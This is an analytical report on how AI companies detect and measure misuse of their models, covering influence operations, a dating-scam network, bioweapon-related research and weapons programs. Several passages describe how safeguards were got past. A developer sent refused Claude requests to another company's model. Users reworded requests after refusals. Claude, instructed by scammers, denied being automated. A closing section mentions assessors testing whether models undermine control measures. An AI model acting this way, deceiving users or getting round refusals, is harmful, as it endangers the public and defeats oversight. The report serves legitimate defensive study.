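A company that bans a propagandist with no audience may have stopped the operation early, or the operation may have been failing anyway. The French advertising agency's network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages before Anthropic disrupted it, and most of those that Anthropic found had attracted little engagement. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build a real audience, but the network had already had plenty of opportunity to find readers. In the Takaichi case, the campaign went ahead after ChatGPT's refusal and still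 attracted almost nobody, so the refusal can't explain its failure.

An operation that reaches few people can still do harm. Anthropic rated a campaign by supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition group as Category 2. The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude study about 8,400 of his posts, and used it to hold political conversations with his contacts. They also built profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. These people could be in danger even if nobody else ever saw the messages.

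Detection can still be useful when few people have seen the content. The Burke Institute's operators could have used its website, index and list of supposed experts for years, and exposure gives editors and readers a reason to distrust this material. Exposure can also prompt publishers to act. Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT*, citing NBC News, reports that Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles under the names of four of the journalists invented for the Iranian campaign, and later removed their pages.

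### Counting the victims of a dating network

For some frauds, an AI company can use its own records to count the people reached. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run many of the profiles on them. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person, or nearly seven a day.

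The apps advertised their service as fully human. Users had a quota of messages and matches and paid for more with in-app coins. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio paid them to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that anyone who became suspicious would see a live person. Claude was instructed to deny being automated and to deflect requests for calls or photos.

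These figures are firmer than most estimates of propaganda's reach because the conversations passed through Claude, but they do not measure how much money people lost. OpenAI did find figures for money in a romance scam run from Cambodia, but could not verify them. The scammers' reports suggested that they were making thousands of dollars a day, and gave an estimated "kill" value for each victim, meaning how much they hoped to take in a final payment.

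The dating studio also divided its work among several companies' models. Claude held the conversations, a smaller model suggested replies for the paid workers, and an image model made profile pictures. The image model's company might have seen only requests for portraits. Even in Claude's conversations, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies so they could investigate how the operation had used their models.

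Operators can also keep some of their work out of any AI company's view by running models on their own machines. The Chinese law enforcement user described teams doing this with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### When a company sees only a plan

The users behind the Chinese posts about tariffs also asked ChatGPT for a surveillance system concept. The system would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons," download their videos for analysis and send warnings about risks. The users' language resembled that of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish where they worked. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it.

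This exchange is evidence that someone wanted the system, but it can't show whether anyone built it or whom they watched. Investigators could search for a propagandist's hashtag, but a working surveillance system might leave no public trace, and the people it monitored might never know.

A company can see more of an operation when its model is part of the system. Anthropic found a Chinese municipal cyber police unit using Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Anthropic could see from Claude's records what went into the reports, but not what the police did to the people named in them.

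## Can monitoring detect work on biological and other weapons?

Catastrophic-risk testing can show that a model is able to help with dangerous biology, but not whether anyone has asked it to. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as the company knew, no other firm had published evidence of this kind. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The report also covers six cases of work on conventional weapons, in which the purpose was usually much clearer.

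### The five biological cases

In May 2026, a classifier blocked every exchange connected with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Because the work was planned at a military institute, Anthropic investigated further and found a covert platform for life scientists.

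The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to receive the requests that Claude refused. Claude wrote much of the code for this arrangement, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether it answered those requests.

The chikungunya research went ahead even though the classifier had stopped the proposal. Anthropic later found that Claude had helped edit write-ups of the research, which described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms.

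Anthropic disclosed what prompted its investigation only in the chikungunya case. In the avian influenza case, it says only that in May 2026 it "discovered" a researcher studying how a highly dangerous strain of the virus adapts to mammals. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project was at an early stage, but the researcher's data suggested the group probably had the virus in its laboratory.

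These exchanges all took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic credits this to its classifiers, which block this kind of research on stronger models. It judges that the researcher got limited and mostly clerical help, but "clerical" seems too modest because Claude also helped plan studies and interpret results. Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt by the researcher to use a stronger model, so it is hard to check whether the classifiers kept the work on weaker ones.

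Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, to write a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. In about an hour, Claude drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system.

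Knowing which genes do this is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the effect. Gounder's summary of the case reverses the aim and describes an attempt to make the viruses better at evading immune defenses.

The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimizing them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the compounds could also be starting points for paralyzing agents. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research program and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

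### What the classifiers were built to stop

Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the toxin work through, and the company says this was by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The toxin researchers, however, were trained scientists studying new compounds.

This design reflects earlier testing, which found that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so novices seemed the more urgent concern. Anthropic says it can no longer give assurance that its current models are well below that level.

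*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The specialists saw the chief threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Anthropic's five cases involve a different group, users who already had scientific training and, in several cases, access to laboratories. The cases can't show whether novices are also trying, or how many give up when a classifier blocks them.

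Anthropic banned both toxin researchers under its regional policy for using Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it, so it did not have to decide whether their science was dangerous. This made the bans easier to justify, but a scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have violated that policy.

### Why one request can't show intent

Biological research is often dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, for example, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. A request to explain or modify such a substance may read the same whether the user wants a medicine or a weapon.

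Asking the user doesn't settle the matter either, because a hostile user can lie and an honest one may not know the answer. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research because their superiors had not told them the program's overall goal. One of those scientists could have sincerely but wrongly told a chatbot that the work was peaceful.

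Investigators therefore look beyond the request. They may find that a user has hidden a location or identity, shares access with people Anthropic has already banned, or keeps rewording requests after a refusal. Information about an institution can show who funds the work and whether the military is involved. According to NBC News, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams, in all five cases Anthropic suspected a link to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate concealment of location and identity, or both.

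These signals differ greatly in value. Suppose that 1 in 100 biologists who use Claude from blocked countries works for a weapons program. All 100 have to get around the block, so knowing that one of them did so leaves the probability that they work for a weapons program at 1%.

Now suppose that half of the weapons researchers, but only 5% of the others, obscure the identity of what they are studying. For a researcher who does this, the probability of working for a weapons program is

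(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

If the researcher also works at a military institute, and such jobs are five times as common among weapons researchers as among the others, the probability rises to about 34%. This assumes that the two signals are independent. A military institute could require all its staff to be vague, including those who develop vaccines, in which case the second signal would add less.

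A probability of 34% would be a strong reason to investigate, and perhaps to cut off access, given how much harm a biological weapon could do, even though the researcher would probably be innocent.

### How biosecurity experts read the cases

In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes two experts who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors were covertly using AI to build harmful pathogens.

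Others were much more cautious. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether or how the research was related to a state weapons program. All the pathogens in the cases already circulate in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious by itself. Military involvement isn't decisive either, because the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops.

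Koblentz would want to know a researcher's publication record and interests, the institution's affiliations and funding, and whether the country has an active biological weapons program. Anthropic withheld the names and countries, so outsiders can't check these things or use them to decide between Weber's interpretation and Koblentz's.

An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously thought the cases could be explained by legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology.

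Weber's description goes beyond what Anthropic claims. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, although he found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function work. The published evidence fits Koblentz's reading better. It establishes that scientists concealed who or where they were and used Claude for research with dangerous applications, but it does not establish that any of them belonged to a weapons program.

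The case for acting anyway is that the harm could be very large. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. If that is right, some of the scientists who seek covert access could work for such a program, even if most do not.

### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. In those, Claude's contribution ranged from organizing documents to substantial research assistance.

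The search began with institutions rather than dangerous words, so it could find toxin research that a classifier lets through. It would be less useful against a scientist whose institution Anthropic doesn't know or can't identify. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not describe the projects or say how many were dual-use. "Some" could mean three projects or fifteen, and the risk would look quite different in each case.

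The sweep also had no comparison group. A similar search of accounts at American or European universities would surely find biologists studying viruses and toxins too. Without that comparison, the sweep is weak evidence that research at these institutions is unusually dangerous, though it is good evidence that their scientists want to use Claude.

### Trusted access and what it costs

Anthropic concluded from its cases that a classifier alone can't allow beneficial research and prevent harmful research when the two look the same. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-access programs, which loosen restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Classifiers would still restrict the most dangerous content, and the company would need to keep enough data to detect misuse by trusted users.

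Weber likewise wants only trusted researchers to have access to models with this level of biological ability. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, agrees. Esvelt argued in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) that companies should withhold a wider range of biological information from all but approved users.

Broad restrictions also affect people with harmless requests. Anthropic assessed Fable 5, a more capable model than Opus 5, and found that it could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. The company therefore released it with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier detected such a request, the system sent it to Opus 5 instead, so people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework often got the weaker model.

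In June 2026 an anonymous biologist objected to this approach in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk without much public evidence that its models were competent at biology. The biologist also warned that applying the same restrictions to every new model could hold back laboratory science and the search for new treatments.

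Anthropic revised the classifier that August and reported that the system sent 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, Opus 5. This mostly helped with health questions, education and clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

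Rerouting also offers only partial protection. These requests went to Opus 5, which wrote the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. Anthropic considers Opus 5 much less useful than Fable 5 to a malicious biologist, but it can evidently do a good deal of a scientist's planning.

A switch between models in the middle of a project can also make honest scientists' results harder to reproduce, so IntuitionLabs (2026) advises researchers to record exactly which model answered each request and to repeat important analyses.

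A trusted-access program can spare approved scientists some of this trouble, but joining one takes work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organization to verify its identity and to show that the proposed research is consistent with its mission. It may use the model only for the purposes in its approved application. Its other obligations include:

- keeping channels for reporting misconduct
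- controlling the risk that an employee will abuse the access
- naming a person to oversee the program
- telling OpenAI within 24 hours about suspected misuse
- covering certain costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms

A large drug company probably has most of these arrangements already, but a small laboratory may not, and a scientist without an institution would struggle to qualify. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with service agreements with the company, and admits that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

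Anthropic has a similar Life Sciences Verification Program. It was still invite-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organizations can access the company's most capable model for biology through its verification programs.

Verification would have made some of the five cases harder to carry out. The reseller's customer, for example, would have put an approved laboratory's access at risk by borrowing its account. But checking an institution can't reveal a secret purpose that its own scientists don't know about, and a trusted employee can still misuse legitimate access. Scientists in blocked countries would remain excluded even if their work were harmless, so they would still have a reason to seek access covertly.

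The companies also decide for themselves whom to trust. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the five cases, but stressed that these efforts were voluntary. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

Anthropic does biology research itself, so some of the scientists who apply for access may be its competitors. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought the firm Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. This possible competition is a reason to want outside scrutiny of how Anthropic chooses among applicants, though it doesn't show that the company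 treats them unfairly.

### A rocket test in Yemen

Investigators usually find more evidence of purpose in work on conventional weapons. The longest-range program that Anthropic found belonged to a group in northern Yemen, which used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a set of other missiles, including a hypersonic design. Anthropic did not name the group, but Volz thought the context clearly pointed to the Iran-backed Houthis.

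The group ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote guidance software, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group's members hid what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but enough got through for the work to continue.

The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. This request gave Anthropic evidence of a physical test, which the software alone could not have provided. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into service, though it could see only part of the program.

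The other five cases involved actors in Russia and China.

| Actor | What Claude helped with | How far the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones that could select and attack targets, including people, without human approval | Tests in simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| A defense researcher in China | Software for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defenses | 12 versions |
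| An actor linked to a Chinese defense manufacturer | A specification and a proposal for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of more than 200 pages, revised over many drafts |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Finding suppliers and drafting purchasing documents | Purchasing for several customers, including one order described as already shipped |
| A team of three in China | Public information about microwave weapons and their suppliers | A 23-page report for senior leaders |

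Even here, the purpose was not always obvious from one request or one account. Eight of the Russian freelancers' nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, with nothing about weapons.

Partway through the Chinese air defense project, the user changed the standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. An investigator could have told from earlier versions that the software was military, but this change showed whom the user had in mind.

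Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. They may work better than the biological classifier did against the toxin projects, because missile guidance software has fewer peaceful uses than a study of venom. The Moscow purchasing case will probably remain difficult, because a classifier that blocked requests for price quotes would also block ordinary businesses.

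### What a ban can achieve

Banning users does not remove the help a model has already given them. By the time Anthropic closed the Yemeni group's accounts, the group had built a set of simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. The Chinese air defense researcher was also running a separate model on an internal network and had connected the software to it. The customer who wanted an orthopoxvirus application had a complete draft within an hour, before most investigations could have begun.

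A ban can deny help with the work that remains. This could matter a great deal to the Yemeni group, which needed to find out why its rocket had just failed. Its offline tools could run simulations but might not replace an assistant that could diagnose faults and rewrite the software. The orthopoxvirus researcher's experiments would take far longer than writing the application, and Claude could have helped analyze every result.

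The loss is smaller if the user can easily switch to another model or regain access to the same one. The operator of the chikungunya platform was using Claude again within days of the May bans, and the research continued, so the bans seem to have interrupted it at most.

Investigators also learn things that remain useful after the ban. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally pieced together information about weapons programs from recovered hardware and public sources, often after someone has built the weapon. Anthropic saw the Yemeni group's plans while its rocket was still failing, and passed information to public and private partners. A missile program needs parts and test sites, which gives those partners other ways to slow it down.

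## What does detection miss, and how could outsiders tell?

Investigators can describe only the actors they caught. An AI company may miss others because it has no record of what they did, because the record points to the wrong person, or because it sees only part of an operation. It may also catch an actor too late to prevent the harm, or fail to recognize someone it has already banned.

### How misuse escapes notice

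The developer of an open-weight model can't see what an attacker does with it on their own machine. At a conference in November 2026, Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a health care organization in Argentina. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a common type of website flaw. Loui was discussing attackers who use older, freely available models such as DeepSeek. If this attacker ran such a model privately, no AI company's threat intelligence team could have seen the requests.

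Zero data retention can have a similar effect on a model that a company hosts itself. A classifier may still block a request as it arrives, but an investigator who gets a tip a month later has no conversation to read. No company seems to have published a case of misuse that went undetected for this reason, but this is weak reassurance because the company would have had little evidence to report.

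When an actor uses several providers, as the studio behind the fake dating profiles did, each provider may see only part of the activity. The French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 organizations also had agents check findings from different AI models.

Detection can also come too late because attacks are now fast. Anthropic describes a break-in at a software company that took only hours from first access to bulk data theft. In another case, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes ten days, as Anthropic's did for GTG-1002, can't prevent a three-hour attack, so prevention depends on automated blocks and very fast alarms. Some damage also outlasts the ban. The activist tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have infected the victim again.

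A banned actor may open another account. Anthropic recognized the operator of the covert platform for life scientists after a ban, but a returning actor it failed to recognize would look like a new customer and might appear in its statistics as two people.

### Stolen and resold access

When criminals use a stolen API key, as in the Storm-2139 case, the AI company has a record of the requests, but under an innocent customer's name. Anthropic points out that criminals can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing power at someone else's expense, and use it to hide their identity.

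This cover can last for weeks. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Extortionists suspected of links to the ShinyHunters collective used one victim's key for about three weeks, and in that time they compromised a French retail chain and kept attacking a nonprofit. The key's owner may notice first, because the owner gets the bill.

Criminals also supply stolen keys to resellers, who use each one until it stops working and then switch to the next. A provider that closes one compromised account may therefore interrupt many buyers only briefly.

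Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group of resellers that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials. Anthropic would have had no record of those requests, even though the buyers thought they were using Claude. An attacker's claim to have used a particular model is therefore weak evidence that the attacker used it.

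Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and failed. Anthropic says all the stolen keys in its cases came from customers' systems and that the attackers did not break into its own. These attempts are good evidence that some criminals still value the best closed models, even though they could run others without being monitored.

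### Why attackers might leave monitored services

In June 2025, Schneier wrote in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that company reports offered only a "brief window" into misuse, because threat actors would be running models locally the following year. A June 2026 essay, *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, examines this possibility in more detail and identifies six sources of evidence about attackers' use of AI.

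| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models' hacking ability | What a model can do under controlled conditions | Models soon master new tests, and real networks have live defenders |
| Defenders' use of AI to find flaws | What attackers with similar tools might achieve | Companies publish selectively, and attackers use different tools |
| Public attack frameworks | Methods available to anyone | Skilled groups probably have better private tools |
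| Criminal forums and markets | What criminals buy and what they think of it | Sellers exaggerate, and sophisticated groups rarely take part |
| Evidence from victims' systems | What an attacker did, sometimes with traces of AI | Many victims stay silent, and attackers can hide or fake the traces |
| AI companies' records | What a user asked and how the model answered | They exclude privately run models, and the company decides what to share |

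According to the essay, AI companies' records are the clearest and most detailed of the six sources. The others can complement them but often can't show whether a model was involved. Evidence from victims is also scarce. The essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

Evidence from forums can go out of date quickly. The essay cites a study by Dupont and colleagues, which found that criminals in discussions between January and July 2025 were mostly skeptical about AI's value for attacks. A year later, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that hackers were growing more comfortable with AI and that underground markets were selling modified models and AI hacking services.

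According to the essay, attackers will probably leave monitored services under any one of these conditions:

- Open-weight models become about as cost-effective as closed ones.
- Safeguards on closed models become too restrictive for attacks.
- Most attacks no longer need the best models.

An open-weight model can be cost-effective for an attacker even if it is less capable than a closed one, because the attacker can run it for longer or build better software around it. The essay mentions Claude Fable 5 as an example of a closed model with very restrictive safeguards.

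So when a safeguard refuses an attacker, investigators may lose sight of what the attacker does next. The refusal could easily be worth the lost evidence if the attacker has to switch to a much weaker model, because the victims may then face a less effective attack. This benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve. Once a free model is just as useful, a refusal barely slows the attacker, but investigators still lose track of them. Axios reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones.

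Anthropic's September 2026 report provides some evidence against the idea that attackers are rapidly leaving monitored services. Its cases ran from December 2025 to August 2026, and in all but one the actors used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. The exception was an effort to train a rival model on Claude's answers. Many attackers were therefore still using a monitored service, though not its strongest models. But the report can't show how many attackers had left Claude, because they would not appear in it.

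### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Five months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations defend against cyberattacks, provided a useful test of the essay's argument. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 24, 2026) covers attacks that use agent frameworks such as ARTEX, which security testers originally used to look for weaknesses. Johnson reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

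The open models fit the essay's prediction well. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. An attacker who only needs to find an old, unpatched flaw has little reason to pay for the best model or accept its monitoring.

The resellers complicate the prediction because, if they pass requests to a commercial model, its provider still has the conversations and could find these attackers by getting better at detecting stolen keys. The provider has no conversations to check when someone runs an open model at home.

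The NCSC's account also doesn't show that safeguards drove anyone away from monitored services. The agency stressed low cost, and some of the attackers may never have used a monitored service. Its evidence is stronger on where attackers are now, although it didn't publish figures for how many used open models and how many used resold access.

The NCSC learned of these attacks because organizations reported them, so an attack can still be discovered even when the requests are not visible. Fast, automated attacks are easier to notice, but a slow and careful intruder might go undetected by both the AI company and the victim. This matches the essay's prediction that defenders will get more data about common attacks while the most advanced ones become harder to detect.

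Evidence from victims may also become less useful for identifying attackers. Security analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target. Analysts have traditionally linked attacks by finding the same malicious program in several places, and they can't do that if each program appears only once.

Outsiders can count some of the tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch had tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 computers. This count doesn't depend on any AI company's records, so repeating it could reveal a trend. But honest security testers use the same frameworks, so the count doesn't show how many attackers there are.

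### Why published cases can't give a miss rate

A miss rate is the share of all malicious actors that a company failed to find:

miss rate = unseen actors ÷ (found actors + unseen actors).

Published cases are only some of those a company finds, and they don't show how many it misses. Suppose a company finds 500 actors misusing its models and publishes 20 cases. The public would see the same 20 cases whether the company had missed another 500 actors (50% of the total) or another 9,500 (95%).

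The unseen actors may also differ from the ones a company catches. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) warn that this would bias any analysis of observed misuse, and that collecting more cases would not necessarily fix it. For instance, catching a thousand more careless criminals would reveal very little about careful spies. Sastry worked at OpenAI, so the warning did not come only from outside the industry.

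The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing, because more sophisticated actors may deliberately choose open models or other providers. This is plausible, but sophisticated attackers don't always avoid monitoring. GTG-20006, the suspected Russian state actor, used Claude throughout its operations.

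### Estimating the unseen from two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists can catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. Investigators could try this method, called capture-recapture, with two channels for finding misuse, such as an AI company's classifiers and a security firm's work for victims.

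Suppose that the classifiers find 200 actors, the security firm finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. The classifiers found 60 of the firm's 150 actors, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all actors, the total is

200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500.

The two lists contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different actors, which leaves an estimated 210 unseen.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an actor more likely to be on the other. This is probably false, because someone careless enough to trigger a classifier may also leave obvious traces on a victim's network. In the following invented population, both channels find careless actors much more easily than careful ones.

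| | Careless actors | Careful actors | All actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by the classifiers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Found by the security firm | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Found by both | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Found by neither | 44 | 666 | 710 |

The investigators see the same totals as before (200, 150 and 60), so they again estimate 500 actors, with 210 unseen. But there are actually 1,000, of whom 710 are unseen. Careless actors make up 54 of the 60 matches, so the overlap mostly reflects how well the channels find careless actors.

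Investigators who could tell the two groups apart could estimate each separately, and would correctly get 200 careless actors (120 × 90 ÷ 54) and 800 careful ones (80 × 60 ÷ 6). But the estimate of 800 depends on only six matches. If there had been only three by chance, it would have been 1,600.

Even separate estimates leave out anyone whom neither channel could find. If another 1,000 people were using private models against victims who never noticed, none of the investigators' numbers would change.

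Cooperation between companies also distorts the estimate. In the example with 500 actors, suppose the AI company tells the security firm about 40 actors the firm had not found. The firm's list grows to 190 and the overlap to 100, so the estimate falls to 380, although the number of actors has not changed. Such tips help stop misuse, so giving them up for better statistics would be foolish. The companies could instead record who found each actor independently.

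Mistakes in matching can push the estimate up. If the two companies know 20 of their shared actors by different names and don't realize it, the overlap they count drops from 60 to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. Security firms often use different names for the same group, so this error would be hard to avoid.

### How companies choose their cases

Anthropic favored notable cases in its September 2026 report. That makes sense if the aim is to warn defenders about unfamiliar methods, but readers can't tell from those cases what most misuse looks like.

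Companies are harder to compare because they lack common measures. An outside researcher could not reproduce Anthropic's ARiES scores or apply the method to OpenAI's cases, because it relies on Anthropic's own classifiers and internal intelligence. Influence operations are easier to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic both rate them on the Breakout Scale, and much of the evidence for those ratings is public.

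Companies also have commercial reasons to publish some cases and leave out others. Publishing a frightening case can make a company's model look powerful and its security team look vigilant, but the company may withhold a case that would embarrass a large customer. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that observers questioned Anthropic's motives when it announced that its Mythos model had found hundreds of flaws in well-defended software. The conflict of interest is more direct when a company accuses a rival of copying its model, because the report may damage that rival.

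Political interests could also affect which cases companies report. American AI companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the US government, and reports about Chinese, Russian or Iranian actors are unlikely to offend it. But Anthropic's nine influence cases also included operations from Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and elsewhere in Europe, and one by Iranian opponents of their government. Anthropic therefore doesn't report only on US adversaries, though outsiders can't tell which cases it left out.

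The companies publish some information that is against their own interests. Anthropic disclosed that it banned attackers only after they had stolen data from many organizations, and that Claude had drafted a risky virology proposal without any classifier intervening. These admissions are more credible than a claim that a safeguard worked, because the company had little to gain by inventing them.

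### Checking a company's account from outside

Selection matters less for determining whether a particular operation happened. One well-supported case can establish that attackers have used a model in a certain way, even if nobody knows how common that use is. Outsiders can sometimes check such a case without the AI company's records.

All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The confirmation strengthens Anthropic's attribution, but the case is poor evidence of how well Anthropic's own monitoring works, because Anthropic might not have found the operation without the tip.

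Attackers' own servers can provide evidence of what a model contributed, which outsiders could not establish in the dispute over GTG-1002. The essay on visibility describes two examples. The security firm Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the standing instructions, permissions file and project folder for Claude Code. Check Point Research monitored the infrastructure an attacker was using to develop the VoidLink malware, and used internal documents and code to reconstruct how and when the attacker had used AI. This evidence is detailed and doesn't depend on what an AI company chooses to publish, but researchers can't count on getting into every attacker's server.

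Decoys could produce evidence more regularly. The essay recommends honeypots, which are fake systems that attract attackers so defenders can study them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises organizations to plant similar tripwires where no legitimate user would go. Either could record an agent's behavior whatever model it used, including one running on a private machine. They would mostly catch attackers who scan the internet indiscriminately, and would miss a spy interested in only one ministry.

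The essay also proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to combine signals from model providers, cloud platforms and other companies. The exchange could reveal an operation that no single provider can see in full. For example, a provider with a suspicious set of portraits could learn that another provider has the related conversations. The exchange would still depend on what members chose to contribute, unless governments required them to share certain cases.

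Goldstein and Sastry suggest incident databases like those in aviation and health care, which include near misses as well as accidents. A database of AI misuse could include failed attacks that wouldn't make interesting public reports. They argue that if reporting remains voluntary, companies should be able to report anonymously to a trusted third party. Anonymity would reduce companies' fear of embarrassment, and uniform categories would let researchers compare cases. The database would still leave out actors whom nobody had detected.

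### What the embedded assessors can examine

In 2024, Goldstein and Sastry noted that no third party had verified that AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Two years later, OpenAI began admitting outside assessors to its offices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Their work mostly concerns harm that models might initiate on their own. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation.

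ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyze models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This monitoring therefore covers a model in training, not customers who might be planning fraud or an attack.

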